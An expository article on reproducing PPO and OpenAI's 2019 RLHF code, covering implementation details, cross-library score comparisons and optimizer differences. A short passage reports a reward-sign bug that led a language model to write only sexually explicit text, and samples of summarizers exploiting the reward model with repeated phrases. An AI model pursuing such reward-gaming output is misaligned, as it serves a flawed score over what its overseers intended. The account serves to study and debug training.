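Henderson and colleagues advised researchers to check that a reimplemented baseline matches the original code's results before comparing anything with it. This advice is hard to follow for PPO because the original code exists in several versions. Engstrom and colleagues based their ablations on observations from Henderson's group.

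### Choosing a reference version

Shengyi Huang, Rousslan Dossa, Antonin Raffin, Anssi Kanervisto and Weixun Wang addressed this problem in *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, a checklist published in the ICLR Blog Track in March 2022. Huang was then a graduate researcher, according to his colleague Ben Bales, who recommended the work to a statistics blog in *Details of implementation of machine learning algorithms* (2022). Huang also led the development of CleanRL, a library of reinforcement-learning programs, and Raffin led the development of Stable Baselines3, the current version of Stable Baselines.

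They began with the history of OpenAI's repository. Programmers save a project as a series of snapshots called commits, each with its own identifier, so anyone can go back to the code as it stood on a given day. Five dates matter:

- **July 2017.** OpenAI released PPO with the paper, under the name *pposgd*.
- **November 2017.** OpenAI added a rewritten version, *ppo2*, and renamed the old one *ppo1*. One maintainer explained that *ppo2* should use graphics processors better, because it handles observations from several simulations in one batch.
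- **August 2018.** The maintainers published robot scores for *ppo2*.
- **October 2018.** After further changes, they published Atari scores.
- **January 2020.** They made the last commit, *ea25b9e*.

Huang and his co-authors collected the scores that go with these versions, and ran the last one themselves.

| Version | Breakout | Pong | BeamRider |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ppo1*, from the 2017 paper | 274.8 | 20.7 | 1,590 |
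| *ppo2*, October 2018 benchmark | 114.3 | 13.7 | 1,299 |
| *ppo2*, January 2020 commit | 409.3 ± 31.0 | 20.6 ± 0.4 | 2,628 ± 626 |

A researcher who "reproduced OpenAI's PPO" on Breakout could thus have been aiming for a score of 114, 275 or 409. The group concluded that the revisions affected performance, which is likely, but the runs may also have differed in their set-up. The group reports the number of steps and seeds for the other libraries' scores, but not for the 2018 benchmark.

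One default in the code could easily produce such differences. On Atari, *ppo2* sets the number of parallel games to the number of processor cores. The 2017 paper and the group both used eight games. With eight games of 128 steps, a round contains 1,024 steps, and ten million steps allow about 156,000 gradient steps. On a machine with 32 cores, the same command would collect 4,096 steps per round and take only about 39,000 gradient steps, each on a minibatch four times larger. The settings file doesn't list the number of games, so reading it wouldn't reveal the difference.

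The group adopted the January 2020 commit as "the official PPO implementation". It scored well on Atari and robots, it supported networks with memory and compound actions, and several libraries, including Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL, had already copied its details. The earlier ablation and sweep examined the same code. The definition is sensible, but a program that matches it reproduces the 2020 code rather than the experiments in the 2017 paper.

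### The 37 details

The group sorted the details by the kind of task that needs them, and wrote a separate program for each kind in PyTorch, a neural-network library. (OpenAI's code uses an old version of TensorFlow, which many newcomers struggle to read.)

| Group | Details | Changes to the basic program | Length of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 13 | n/a | 322 lines |
| Atari | 9 | about 40 lines | 339 lines |
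| Robots | 9 | about 25 lines | 331 lines |
| Networks with memory (LSTM) | 5 | about 60 lines, on top of the Atari program | 385 lines |
| Compound actions (MultiDiscrete) | 1 | about 36 lines, on top of the Atari program | 335 lines |

The 37 details cover everything a programmer must get right to match the reference implementation, whether or not the PPO paper mentions it. They include the clipped objective, the entropy bonus and a set of diagnostic numbers the program prints, so the paper left out fewer than 37.

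Each program is a single file because the group argues that spreading an algorithm over many files, as Baselines and most other libraries do, hides the choices that researchers need to see. Comparing two single-file versions of an algorithm shows every line that changed, and any difference in score must come from those lines or from chance. The drawback is that a correction to the core has to be made in every file.

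Two of the core details address mistakes the group often saw in other people's code. The first mistake is to collect data one whole episode at a time. OpenAI's program runs several simulations side by side for a fixed number of steps, learns from the fragments, and then continues each simulation where it stopped, so it can learn from a game of 100,000 steps without storing the whole game. The second mistake is to pick each minibatch at random from the round's data. OpenAI's program shuffles the data and splits it into minibatches, so every sample appears exactly once per pass. Drawing 1,024 samples independently from a round of 1,024 would leave about 37% of the data unused in that pass.

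### Details for Atari

The Atari details mostly concern what the agent sees and when the program treats a game as over. DeepMind's 2015 work on Atari introduced most of them, so only people who knew that work could take them for granted.

With frame skipping, the agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, and the program repeats that action on the frames in between and adds up the rewards. Ten million steps therefore correspond to 40 million frames of play, and comparing a paper that reports steps with one that reports frames requires multiplying the steps by four.

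The program also shows the agent the brighter value of each pixel over the last two frames. The Atari console could display only a limited number of moving objects at once, so some games draw certain objects on even frames and others on odd ones. An agent that saw only every fourth frame might never see the objects drawn on the other set.

In games with several lives, the program treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode during training. Suppose the value network predicts 50 more points just before the agent loses its first life and 45 just after. If the episode continues, the mistake lowers the expected score by about 5 points. If the episode ends there, the expected future score is set to zero, so the mistake lowers it by 50. This teaches the agent to protect its lives, but it also misstates the score the agent could still earn. Other researchers have reported that the rule can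 hurt performance or have advised against it, and the group kept it only because OpenAI's code has it.

**Image scaling.** The program divides pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, by 255 before passing them to the network. In informal tests, the group found that without this division the first update changed the policy enormously. They suspect this happens because the scale of the starting weights assumes small inputs.

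### Details for networks with memory

A single Atari image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The usual remedy is to give the network the last four images at once, but a network with long short-term memory (LSTM) can instead carry an internal state from one step to the next. In these experiments the network received one image at a time, so its internal state had to carry information about the earlier ones.

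Memory complicates PPO because an action's probability depends on the memory state as well as the image. Every probability ratio must be 1 before a round's first update. If an action had a probability of 0.50 when the agent took it, and the training code recomputes it with a blank memory and gets 0.40, the ratio is 0.8 before any learning has happened, which is outside the clipping range of 0.9 to 1.1 that OpenAI uses for Atari.

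OpenAI's code avoids this in three steps:

1. It saves the memory at the start of each round.
2. It keeps the steps from each game in order. With eight games and four minibatches, each minibatch holds the complete 128-step sequences of two games, where a network without memory would get 256 shuffled steps.
3. During training it starts from the saved memory and replays the sequence, clearing the memory wherever a new episode began.

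The remaining detail concerns compound actions in games, where the agent makes several choices at once, such as a direction and a button. The program treats the choices as independent and multiplies their probabilities. OpenAI's system for Dota 2 had four such choices, with up to 30, 4, 189 and 81 options. These make 1,837,080 combinations, but a network that treats the choices separately needs only 304 outputs.

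### What matching learning curves can show

The team compared its program for each set of details, except the core set, with OpenAI's on three tasks, using three seeds per task. They report that the learning curves matched closely, as did other measurements such as the policy and value losses.

Matching scores are stronger evidence of a correct reimplementation when the task is less noisy. If the ± figures for the January 2020 code are standard deviations between seeds, two programs with three seeds each would have to differ by about 50 points on Breakout, or 12% of the score, before the difference could be distinguished from noise. A match on Breakout is therefore informative. On HalfCheetah, where the reference scored 2,149 ± 1,166, they would have to differ by about 1,900 points, so a reimplementation could lose most of its performance and still appear to match. Matching losses make a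 hidden bug less likely, but three seeds are too few to rule one out.

The group also recommends checks that do not depend on averages:

- **Identical seeds.** Run both programs with the same random numbers and find the first step at which an observation, action or value differs. The group found a bug in its own code this way, by comparing it with another PyTorch program. The method works best within one library, because different libraries produce different random numbers from the same seed.
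- **Ratios of 1.** Check that every probability ratio equals 1 in the first minibatch of each round's first pass. Anything else means that the program has not reconstructed the probabilities correctly.
- **KL divergence.** In the group's experience the divergence between the old and new policy usually stays below 0.02. Much larger values suggest a bug.
- **Breakout.** A faithful PPO should score about 400. Many programs on GitHub did not, and the group took this as a sign that they lacked some of OpenAI's details.

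The Breakout rule is convenient, but it only checks whether an implementation matches one version of the code on one game. The program from the 2017 paper would fail it, with a score of 274.8.

### HalfCheetah scores in ten programs

The group also gathered the scores that popular libraries reported for their own PPO. On HalfCheetah they range from about 1,700 to 9,700.

| Program | HalfCheetah score | Steps | Seeds | Task version |
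|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI *ppo1* (2017 paper) | about 1,750 | 1 million | 3 | v1 |
| OpenAI *ppo2* (2018) | 1,669 | not stated | not stated | v2 |
| OpenAI *ppo2* (January 2020) | 2,149 ± 1,166 | not stated | 3 | v2 |
| CleanRL | about 1,683 | 2 million | 2 | v2 |
| ChainerRL | 2,404 ± 185 | 2 million | 10 | v2 |
| Spinning Up | about 3,000 | 3 million | 10 | v3 |
| Tianshou | 4,896 ± 704 | 3 million | 10 | v3 |
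| Tonic | about 5,000 | 5 million | 10 | v3 |
| Stable Baselines3 | 5,819 ± 664 | 1 million | 1 | v3 |
| RLlib | 9,664 | 44 million | 1 | v2 |

RLlib's agent scored 5.5 times as much as the 2017 paper's agent, but it trained on 44 times as much experience. The codebases also used three different versions of the simulated robot. Stable Baselines3 used only one seed, so its ± 664 can't measure variation between training runs and probably measures variation between test episodes.

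The Tianshou row in the group's table seems to contain an error. It lists a score of 7,337 on Hopper, where every other program scores between 2,000 and 2,800. Somebody probably entered the columns in the wrong order, in which case 7,337 is the HalfCheetah score.

The group observes that libraries that follow the January 2020 code report similar results. This holds on Breakout, where Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's code all score between 398 and 409. But on HalfCheetah, Stable Baselines3 reports more than three times CleanRL's score after half as many steps. Differences in task version, seeds or tuning may explain this, but the table can't separate them from differences in the code. Doing so would require running every library on the same tasks for the same number of steps.

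### Five libraries on 56 Atari games

Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran that experiment on Atari. They used differential testing, a software engineering method for comparing two programs by giving them the same input and investigating any difference in output. Because a learning program's output varies from run to run, they compared averages over several runs.

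One study tested the PPO implementations in OpenAI's Baselines, Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, Tianshou and RLlib on 56 games, with five agents for each pairing of library and game, or 1,400 in all. Each library used the settings from the 2017 PPO paper as far as its options allowed. Half of the runs with Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines scored higher than a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with Tianshou and RLlib.

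The three stronger libraries had indistinguishable average scores across all 56 games, but Hundal and colleagues found statistically significant differences between them on nine individual games.

| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines with a shorter time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| DoubleDunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
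| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| ChopperCommand | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |
| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,536 | 9,654 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 |
| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 |
| VideoPinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 72,581 |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 |

The count of nine is probably too high. A difference counted as significant if it had less than a 5% chance of arising by luck, so 56 such tests would produce about three false alarms on average even if the programs were identical. Dividing the 5% threshold by 56, a strict correction for the number of tests, leaves only Atlantis, DoubleDunk, ChopperCommand and Krull, where the differences are very unlikely to be noise.

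The researchers then read the code and found three differences between the stronger libraries:

- **The time limit.** Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL cut a game off after 108,000 frames, which is half an hour of play. Baselines relied on an older version of Gym with a higher limit. With the shorter limit, Baselines agreed with the others on Atlantis, DoubleDunk and Tennis.
- **Gradient clipping.** PyTorch and TensorFlow clip gradients with slightly different functions. The differences in score remained when the researchers switched clipping off everywhere.
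- **Gradient averaging.** Baselines can average gradients over several processes. Switching this off made no difference either.

The results for the other six games remain unexplained. When Hundal and colleagues reported their findings, the developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL pointed to two more inconsistencies, in time-limit handling and value clipping, that might explain them, but the paper reports no test of this.

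ChopperCommand also shows that a match on a few games guarantees little about the others. CleanRL's developers built their PPO to follow the January 2020 code, and the two agree on Breakout, Pong and BeamRider, the three Atari games for which Huang's group published scores. None of those three is among the nine, and on ChopperCommand CleanRL scores seven times as high as Baselines. Hundal and colleagues similarly point out that the small sets of games some researchers recommend to save computing time would have missed six of the nine.

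### Why two libraries scored so badly

Hundal and colleagues attribute the low scores of Tianshou and RLlib to "critical bugs". Tianshou's developers traced their library's problem to a misleading code example in its repository. Hundal and colleagues don't say what was misleading about the example, but the scores in their supplement suggest an answer.

In games where points come one at a time, Tianshou's agents matched those of the stronger libraries. They averaged 20.8 in Pong and 33.0 in Freeway, against 20.5 to 20.9 and 33.0 to 33.1 for the stronger libraries. In Bowling, which has ten frames, they averaged exactly 10.0, against 49 to 60. In Breakout they averaged 20.4, against more than 400. A Breakout wall has 108 bricks and the player has five lives. If 20.4 is the number of bricks cleared per life, the total is 102 per game, roughly what an agent with 400 points has cleared.

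These results would appear if the script recorded rewards after reducing them to their sign and counted each life as a separate game. Both rules are among the nine Atari details and apply only to training. If this reading is right, Tianshou's agents may have played about as well as the others, and its share of superhuman runs reflects how the script recorded scores. Tianshou's own benchmark gives about 400 on Breakout, which fits this explanation.

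RLlib's agents did fail to learn, averaging −19.9 in Pong, where −21 is the worst possible score. But RLlib's developers had reported a score of 201 on Breakout with their own settings and 25 million steps, so the program can learn. Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have configured it wrongly, and RLlib's developers had not responded to their report on PPO. I would draw a narrower conclusion than they do, which is that a competent group following the libraries' own examples still got unusable baselines from two of the five.

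### A published result that did not survive a change of code

Hundal and colleagues also asked whether switching implementations can change a study's conclusion, using DDPG rather than PPO as their example. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), Islam, Henderson and colleagues had looked for good DDPG settings on HalfCheetah, using an implementation that was not the DDPG inventors' own. Hundal and colleagues repeated three of these experiments with Stable Baselines3's DDPG and five seeds per setting.

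| Setting | Best value in the 2017 study | Result with Stable Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | Layers of 400 and 300 units | Tied with two layers of 100 units |
| Reward scale | 1 (no scaling) | Tied with both alternatives |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 was still best |

They describe two of the three outcomes as flipped, but both changed from a clear winner to a tie. With five seeds, a tie can also mean that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. Still, anyone who picked settings from the 2017 study and ran them in a different library may not have gotten the advantage it reported.

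Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers, published between 2017 and 2024, that treat implementations as interchangeable. One of them used different PPO programs for different settings and then compared the settings, some of which differed only slightly. The researchers did not rerun its experiments, so their work is not known to have changed any published PPO result. They presented their study at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2025.

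*How Stable are Baselines* (Janssens, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compares PPO, TD3 and SAC in Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL, with five runs per setting. With the same settings, an algorithm sometimes scored significantly differently in different libraries, but the ranking of the three algorithms mostly stayed the same. The ranking changed when each library used its own default settings. A comparison of PPO with another algorithm is therefore safer if both implementations come from one library and the researcher sets every option explicitly.

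### Learning PPO by rewriting it

Huang and his co-authors wrote their post as a tutorial. It opens with an imaginary first-year master's student who gets PPO working on CartPole in an afternoon and then fails on Atari. In the accompanying videos, the presenter writes each program line by line. Because the files are short and have a known target, a learner can tell whether a rewrite is correct, which is hard from the paper alone.

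Teachers have adopted the approach. Hugging Face's free deep reinforcement learning course has students code PPO from scratch, using CleanRL's version as the model, and points them to Huang's tutorial. ARENA, which trains people for technical work on AI alignment, has participants build PPO and uses the 37 details as reading. When Hundal and colleagues counted, CleanRL had about 4,600 GitHub stars (bookmarks by users), compared with 8,200 for Stable Baselines3 and 15,400 for Baselines. Stars measure interest rather than use, but the group also ranked CleanRL among the four most popular PPO libraries still actively maintained.

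A student who starts new research from one of these files inherits value clipping and OpenAI's error with time limits, which Huang's group kept only to match the original. The student has to read the comments in the post to learn which lines are there only because OpenAI's program had them.

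## Reproducing OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code

A year and a half after the PPO checklist appeared, Huang applied the same method to RLHF. With Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra, he reimplemented OpenAI's first RLHF code for language models and tested the copy against the original. They published the work as *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* on Hugging Face's blog in October 2023 and again in the ICLR blog track in 2024.

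### The 2019 paper and its code

The program belongs to the work that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They started from GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, in a version with 774 million parameters. In the two "stylistic" tasks, the model continued an excerpt from a novel for 24 tokens, and labelers chose the happiest or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. In the other two tasks, it summarized news articles or Reddit posts. The reward model's loss is a four-way version of the pairwise one:

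$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

Here y_b is the continuation that the labeler chose. The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, so a program that minimized it as printed would learn to give the chosen continuation the lowest score.

PPO then trained the policy on two million continuations, with a KL penalty that kept it close to the reference model it started from. The style tasks needed only 5,000 human comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the labelers preferred the trained models to plain GPT-2 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness.

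The group also reported a bug of its own, in which someone reorganizing the code flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the whole of r − β·KL would give −r + β·KL, which rewards the model for departing from natural language and normally produces gibberish. But the same mistake also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the program was apparently maximizing −r − β·KL. The model therefore learned to write fluent text that was as bad as possible by the labelers' standards. Because the labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

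OpenAI released the code in TensorFlow 1. It covers only offline training, in which people label samples from the starting model once, and it runs only with the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). OpenAI has since archived the repository. According to the README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *lm-human-preferences*, the code may no longer work.

### What matched and what did not

Ziegler and colleagues' results with human labels come from the 774M model, while their experiments on the 124M model used an automatic sentiment classifier instead of people. There was therefore no published learning curve for the program OpenAI released, and Huang and colleagues had to run it to get one. They found that it works only on machines with eight 32 GB V100 graphics cards, which only Amazon rented out. Part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or missing, so they substituted similar public data sets.

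According to the README of the reproduction, *lm-human-preference-details* (published under Huang's username, vwxyzjn), both programs used the 124M model with the same starting weights, data processing and settings. Huang ran ten random seeds each for sentiment and descriptiveness, and the learning curves were nearly identical. The charts compare the reward model's score, the KL divergence, the entropy, the value loss and about a dozen other quantities, so a bug would go unnoticed only if it left all of them unchanged. The match is also firmer than the one behind the PPO checklist, which used three seeds per task.

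The curves show how highly the reward model scores each program's output, which is a weaker test than human judgment. One continuation from OpenAI's program, "He's a nice guy. I think he's a nice guy.", scores 2.71, while untrained GPT-2 averages 0.

Huang and colleagues did not reproduce the summarization results. One training run took almost four days and cost about $3,000, at $31.21 an hour, and training was brittle. In OpenAI's paper, the summarizers had become "smart copiers" that skipped uninformative openings and copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. In Huang's run, the reward rose but the copying never appeared. One sample summary in the ICLR version by Huang and colleagues repeats "We're dating now" until it runs out of space. The reward model gave it 2.09. Its KL divergence from the reference model was 19.45, but with β at 0.03 the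 penalty was only about 0.6, leaving a total of 1.50. A sensible one-sentence summary followed by unrelated text scored −0.48.

This does not look like a fault in the reimplementation. Huang and colleagues priced a machine that only OpenAI's program needs, so the run apparently used OpenAI's own code. The released version also lacks the fresh human labels that the paper's summarizers had throughout training. OpenAI reported that summarizers trained without them performed poorly.

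### Prompts and sampling

For the style tasks, each prompt must be 64 tokens long, so the code cuts longer prompts and pads shorter ones. GPT-2 has no padding token because its original training packed many texts end to end. A common workaround is to reuse the EOS token, but OpenAI's code pads with a token ID outside GPT-2's vocabulary, which keeps padding distinct from a real EOS token.

Padding creates a second problem, because GPT-2 also receives the position of each token. Suppose the prompt is "usually" followed by two padding tokens, and the answer is ", he would". If every token is counted, starting from 0, the comma is in position 3, as if two words had come between it and "usually". OpenAI's program numbers the six tokens 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, so the comma is in position 1 and the model gives the answer the same probabilities as it would without padding.

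The program samples each answer from the whole vocabulary. Many text generators drop unlikely tokens first, but this changes the probabilities of the remaining ones, so PPO's log-probabilities would describe a different distribution from the one that produced the answer. The program always generates the full 24 tokens, even if the model produces an EOS token earlier. Hugging Face's software stops at the EOS token by default, so Huang and colleagues had to turn this off to match OpenAI's code.

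The temperature divides the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.7 for the style tasks, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If two candidate tokens have raw outputs of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 81% at 0.7. The program has to divide by the temperature again when it computes log-probabilities for training. In an informal test without this step, Huang and colleagues saw the KL divergence rise faster than expected and performance get worse.

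The 2019 program checks for a period or line break, instead of the EOS token, to decide whether an answer is complete. For the style tasks, it looks for a period between tokens 16 and 24, cuts the text there, and passes the shortened text to the reward model. An answer without such a period gets a fixed score of −1. Ziegler and colleagues wanted labelers to compare whole sentences, and called this rule a crude approximation of that. Summaries need a line break between tokens 55 and 75.

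### The reward model and the value head

The reward model reads the prompt and the answer together and outputs a number at every token, but the code uses only the last one. The layer that outputs these numbers starts with random weights whose standard deviation is 1/√(d + 1), where *d* is the width of the model. For the 124M model, *d* is 768 and the standard deviation is 0.036. Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 paper, on the later summarization work, gives the formula without the square root, which would make the 124M model's starting weights about 28 times smaller.

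Because there are so few labels, the reward model trains on each one only once, and the step size falls to zero during that single pass. The program then rescales the scores so that answers from the reference model have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the raw scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the program multiplies each score by 0.5 and subtracts 1.5, so a raw score of 7 becomes 2. The paper's stated reason is consistency across training. The rescaling also ensures that the fixed score of −1 is a low one. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, −1 is worse than about 84% of the reference model's answers, whereas without rescaling it might have been a good score.

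The value head, an extra output layer that predicts future reward, starts with all its weights at zero. Its first predictions are therefore 0, which is also the average score of the untrained policy, so the advantages don't start with arbitrary errors.

### The KL penalty, token by token

In the paper, the KL penalty applies to the answer as a whole. The code charges it at each token and adds the reward model's score at the last one:

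$$r_t = -\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) - \log \pi_{ref}(a_t|s_t)\big] + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the answer ", he would". The table uses their log-probabilities, a score of 0.4 and β = 0.15.

| Token | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Difference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
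| , | −3.321 | −3.653 | −0.332 | 0.050 |
| he | −4.998 | −5.041 | −0.043 | 0.006 |
| would | −3.869 | −3.234 | 0.635 | 0.305 |

(Their example adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, which would reward the policy for drifting.) The three rewards sum to 0.361, the same as 0.4 minus 0.15 times the total difference of 0.261. The sums agree because the discount factor is 1, so applying the penalty per token doesn't change the training objective. But it gives PPO information about where the drift happened, which in this case was at "would".

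In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, the KL penalty kept the policy near text that the reward model could score. It also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labelers judged only style. Without the penalty, GPT-2 trained for positive sentiment wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!", and replacing it with an entropy bonus also produced nonsense.

The right strength of the penalty is hard to fix in advance. With the same β, different random seeds ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the models hard to compare. For some experiments, the group therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

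$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{target}}{\mathrm{KL}_{target}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

If the target is 6 and the measured KL divergence is 12, the relative error of 1 is clipped to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At this rate, β doubles in 35 batches, out of roughly 1,950 in a run. The code divides a step count by a "horizon" of 10,000 instead of using a constant of 0.1, but the result is about the same if the count is the 1,024 answers in a batch.

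Huang and colleagues' post says the controller tracks the divergence between the current policy and the previous one, but the formula in OpenAI's paper and the controller in PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library both measure divergence from the reference model. The paper also gives a target of 10 for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness, while the post lists 6 for both. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, practitioners have since gone back to a small constant β, or have dropped the penalty entirely when training models to reason.

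### Whitening and the rest of PPO

Before computing advantages, the program whitens the rewards in each minibatch by subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation, and adding the mean back. Suppose every answer in a minibatch scores 2 and the KL penalty is still zero. Each answer then has 23 rewards of 0 followed by one of 2, with mean 0.083 and standard deviation 0.40. After whitening, the last reward is 4.88 and the others are −0.13. The total for each answer is still 2 because the program added the mean back.

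The program also whitens the advantages, this time without adding the mean back. When computing the variance, PyTorch by default divides by *n* − 1, while TensorFlow divides by *n*. In Huang and colleagues' example with nine numbers, this changes the standard deviation by 6%. In a batch of 1,024 answers of 24 tokens, the difference is about 0.002%.

Ziegler and colleagues used Baselines' *ppo2* with mostly default settings, and their loss clips the value function as Baselines does. They also turned dropout off. With dropout on, the program would recompute an action's probability with different units dropped, so the ratios of new to old probabilities would differ from 1 before the policy was updated. Each of the eight parallel processes uses its own random seed for sampling, but all eight shuffle the prompts with the same seed, which Huang and colleagues believe is a bug.

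| Step | Stated in the paper | Only in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Start and end with a period | Padding token outside the vocabulary, adjusted positions |
| Sampling | Temperature, 24 tokens | No early stop at the EOS token |
| Incomplete answers | Fixed score of −1 | |
| Reward model | Random last layer, one pass, normalized scores | Scale of the random weights, step size falling to zero |
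| Value head | | Starts at zero |
| KL penalty | Formula for the whole answer, controller for β | Charged per token |
| PPO settings | *ppo2*, discount of 1, no dropout | Reward and advantage whitening, value clipping, step size falling to zero |

### Two versions of Adam

Huang and colleagues found one further difference that neither OpenAI's paper nor its code reveals, because it lies in the software libraries underneath. Adam keeps a running average *m* of each weight's gradient and a running average *v* of the squared gradient. Both start at zero and are too small during the first steps, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ at step *t* to get corrected values, m̂ and v̂. (These two β's have nothing to do with the KL penalty.) It also adds epsilon to the denominator. PyTorch's *Adam* adds it after the correction and TensorFlow adds it before, and the 2014 paper that introduced Adam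 contains both forms. With step size α, the updates are

$$\text{PyTorch: } \frac{\alpha\,\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{TensorFlow: } \frac{\alpha\,\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon/\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

With the usual β₂ of 0.999, √(1 − β₂) is 0.032, so at the first step the effective epsilon in TensorFlow's Adam optimizer is about 32 times the value the programmer set. For a weight with a gradient of 0.0001 and an epsilon of 0.00001, the first update is about 0.24 times the learning rate, compared with 0.91 times if epsilon were used as set.

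- **PyTorch** adds 0.00001 to 0.0001. The step is 0.0001/0.00011, or 0.91 of the learning rate.
- **TensorFlow** adds 0.00001 to the uncorrected root, which is only 0.0000032. The step is 0.0000032/0.0000132, or 0.24 of the learning rate.

If the gradient stays the same, the gap closes slowly:

| Step | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
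| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

TensorFlow's form thus acts like a warm-up period, in which training starts with small steps, even though no one configured one. The paper's settings for the style tasks give runs of about 7,800 steps, so the gap lasts for roughly the first eighth of training.

To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues saved the prompts, answers and rewards from a run of OpenAI's program and used them as input to their own program. They compared the policies after the first two passes over the data. The last column is for a version of Adam that they wrote in PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula.

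| | OpenAI's program | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the starting policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

PyTorch's Adam moved the policy about six times as far in KL divergence as TensorFlow's, and using TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch removed almost all of the difference. KL grows roughly with the square of the step, so a sixfold gap means steps about 2.5 times as long, similar to the worked example. The post uses an epsilon of 0.00001 in that example but does not give the value in OpenAI's RLHF code. It almost certainly wasn't PyTorch's default of 0.00000001 unless the gradients were tiny, because with that value and a gradient of 0.0001, the two first steps would differ by only 0.3%.

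Huang and colleagues expect the larger updates to make the next round's KL penalty 1.7 times larger. They base this on the average change in log-probability on the tokens that the model had just trained on. But the penalty applies to fresh samples, for which the approximate KL is probably a better guide, so the increase may be closer to sixfold.

The 124M model trained about equally well with either version of Adam. With GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), PyTorch's Adam caused large spikes in the KL divergence, up to 17.5 in one seed. A possible reason is that a gradient of the same total length, spread over 12 times as many weights, is about 3.5 times smaller for each weight. In the worked example, this would make PyTorch's first step nine times TensorFlow's, up from four. It would also explain why Andrychowicz and colleagues saw no effect from epsilon on simulated robots, whose networks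 are thousands of times smaller.

### Fidelity and necessity

Comparing score curves alone might not have revealed the difference in Adam implementations, because on the 124M model a copy with PyTorch's Adam would have reached about the same score as OpenAI's program. Replaying saved data revealed it by comparing the two programs on identical inputs before random differences could build up.

Matching curves also don't show which details are necessary. Only two experiments in the post, the optimizer swap and the informal temperature test, change a detail and report the result. The copy includes the other details, such as the padding token, the zero value head and the whitening, because the original does. The curves would match just as well if half of these details had no effect. Finding out which ones matter would take ablations like those Engstrom and colleagues ran for PPO, with several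 seeds for each detail. Even then, a detail that has no effect in RLHF at 124 million parameters may matter at 1.5 billion.

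## Reproducing OpenAI's summarization results

Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 summarization models mostly copied sentences from the source text, and Huang's team could not reproduce them. A year later, OpenAI trained new summarization models, which were larger and used more careful labeling. Huang led a reproduction of that work in 2024, this time without any training code to compare against.

### What OpenAI reported and released

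Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The reference summaries were the short "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) summaries that many Reddit users write at the end of long posts. Labelers compared pairs of summaries and agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Agreement had been low in 2019, when the labelers liked copied text that the researchers considered poor.

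People preferred summaries from a 1.3B model trained with PPO to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. They preferred summaries from a 6.7B model trained with PPO about 70% of the time, or 65% after correcting for length.

Stiennon and colleagues released the 64,832 comparisons their labelers made and code for running the trained models, but not the training code. Huang and colleagues had checked their copy of the 2019 program by running the original and comparing learning curves. They could not do that here without the training code, so they worked from the paper, the sampling code and the behavior of the released 1.3B model, and some of their choices are guesses.

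### Three model sizes, four seeds, one learning rate

Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They ran the whole pipeline (supervised fine-tuning, reward model, PPO) on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters, with four random seeds at each size.

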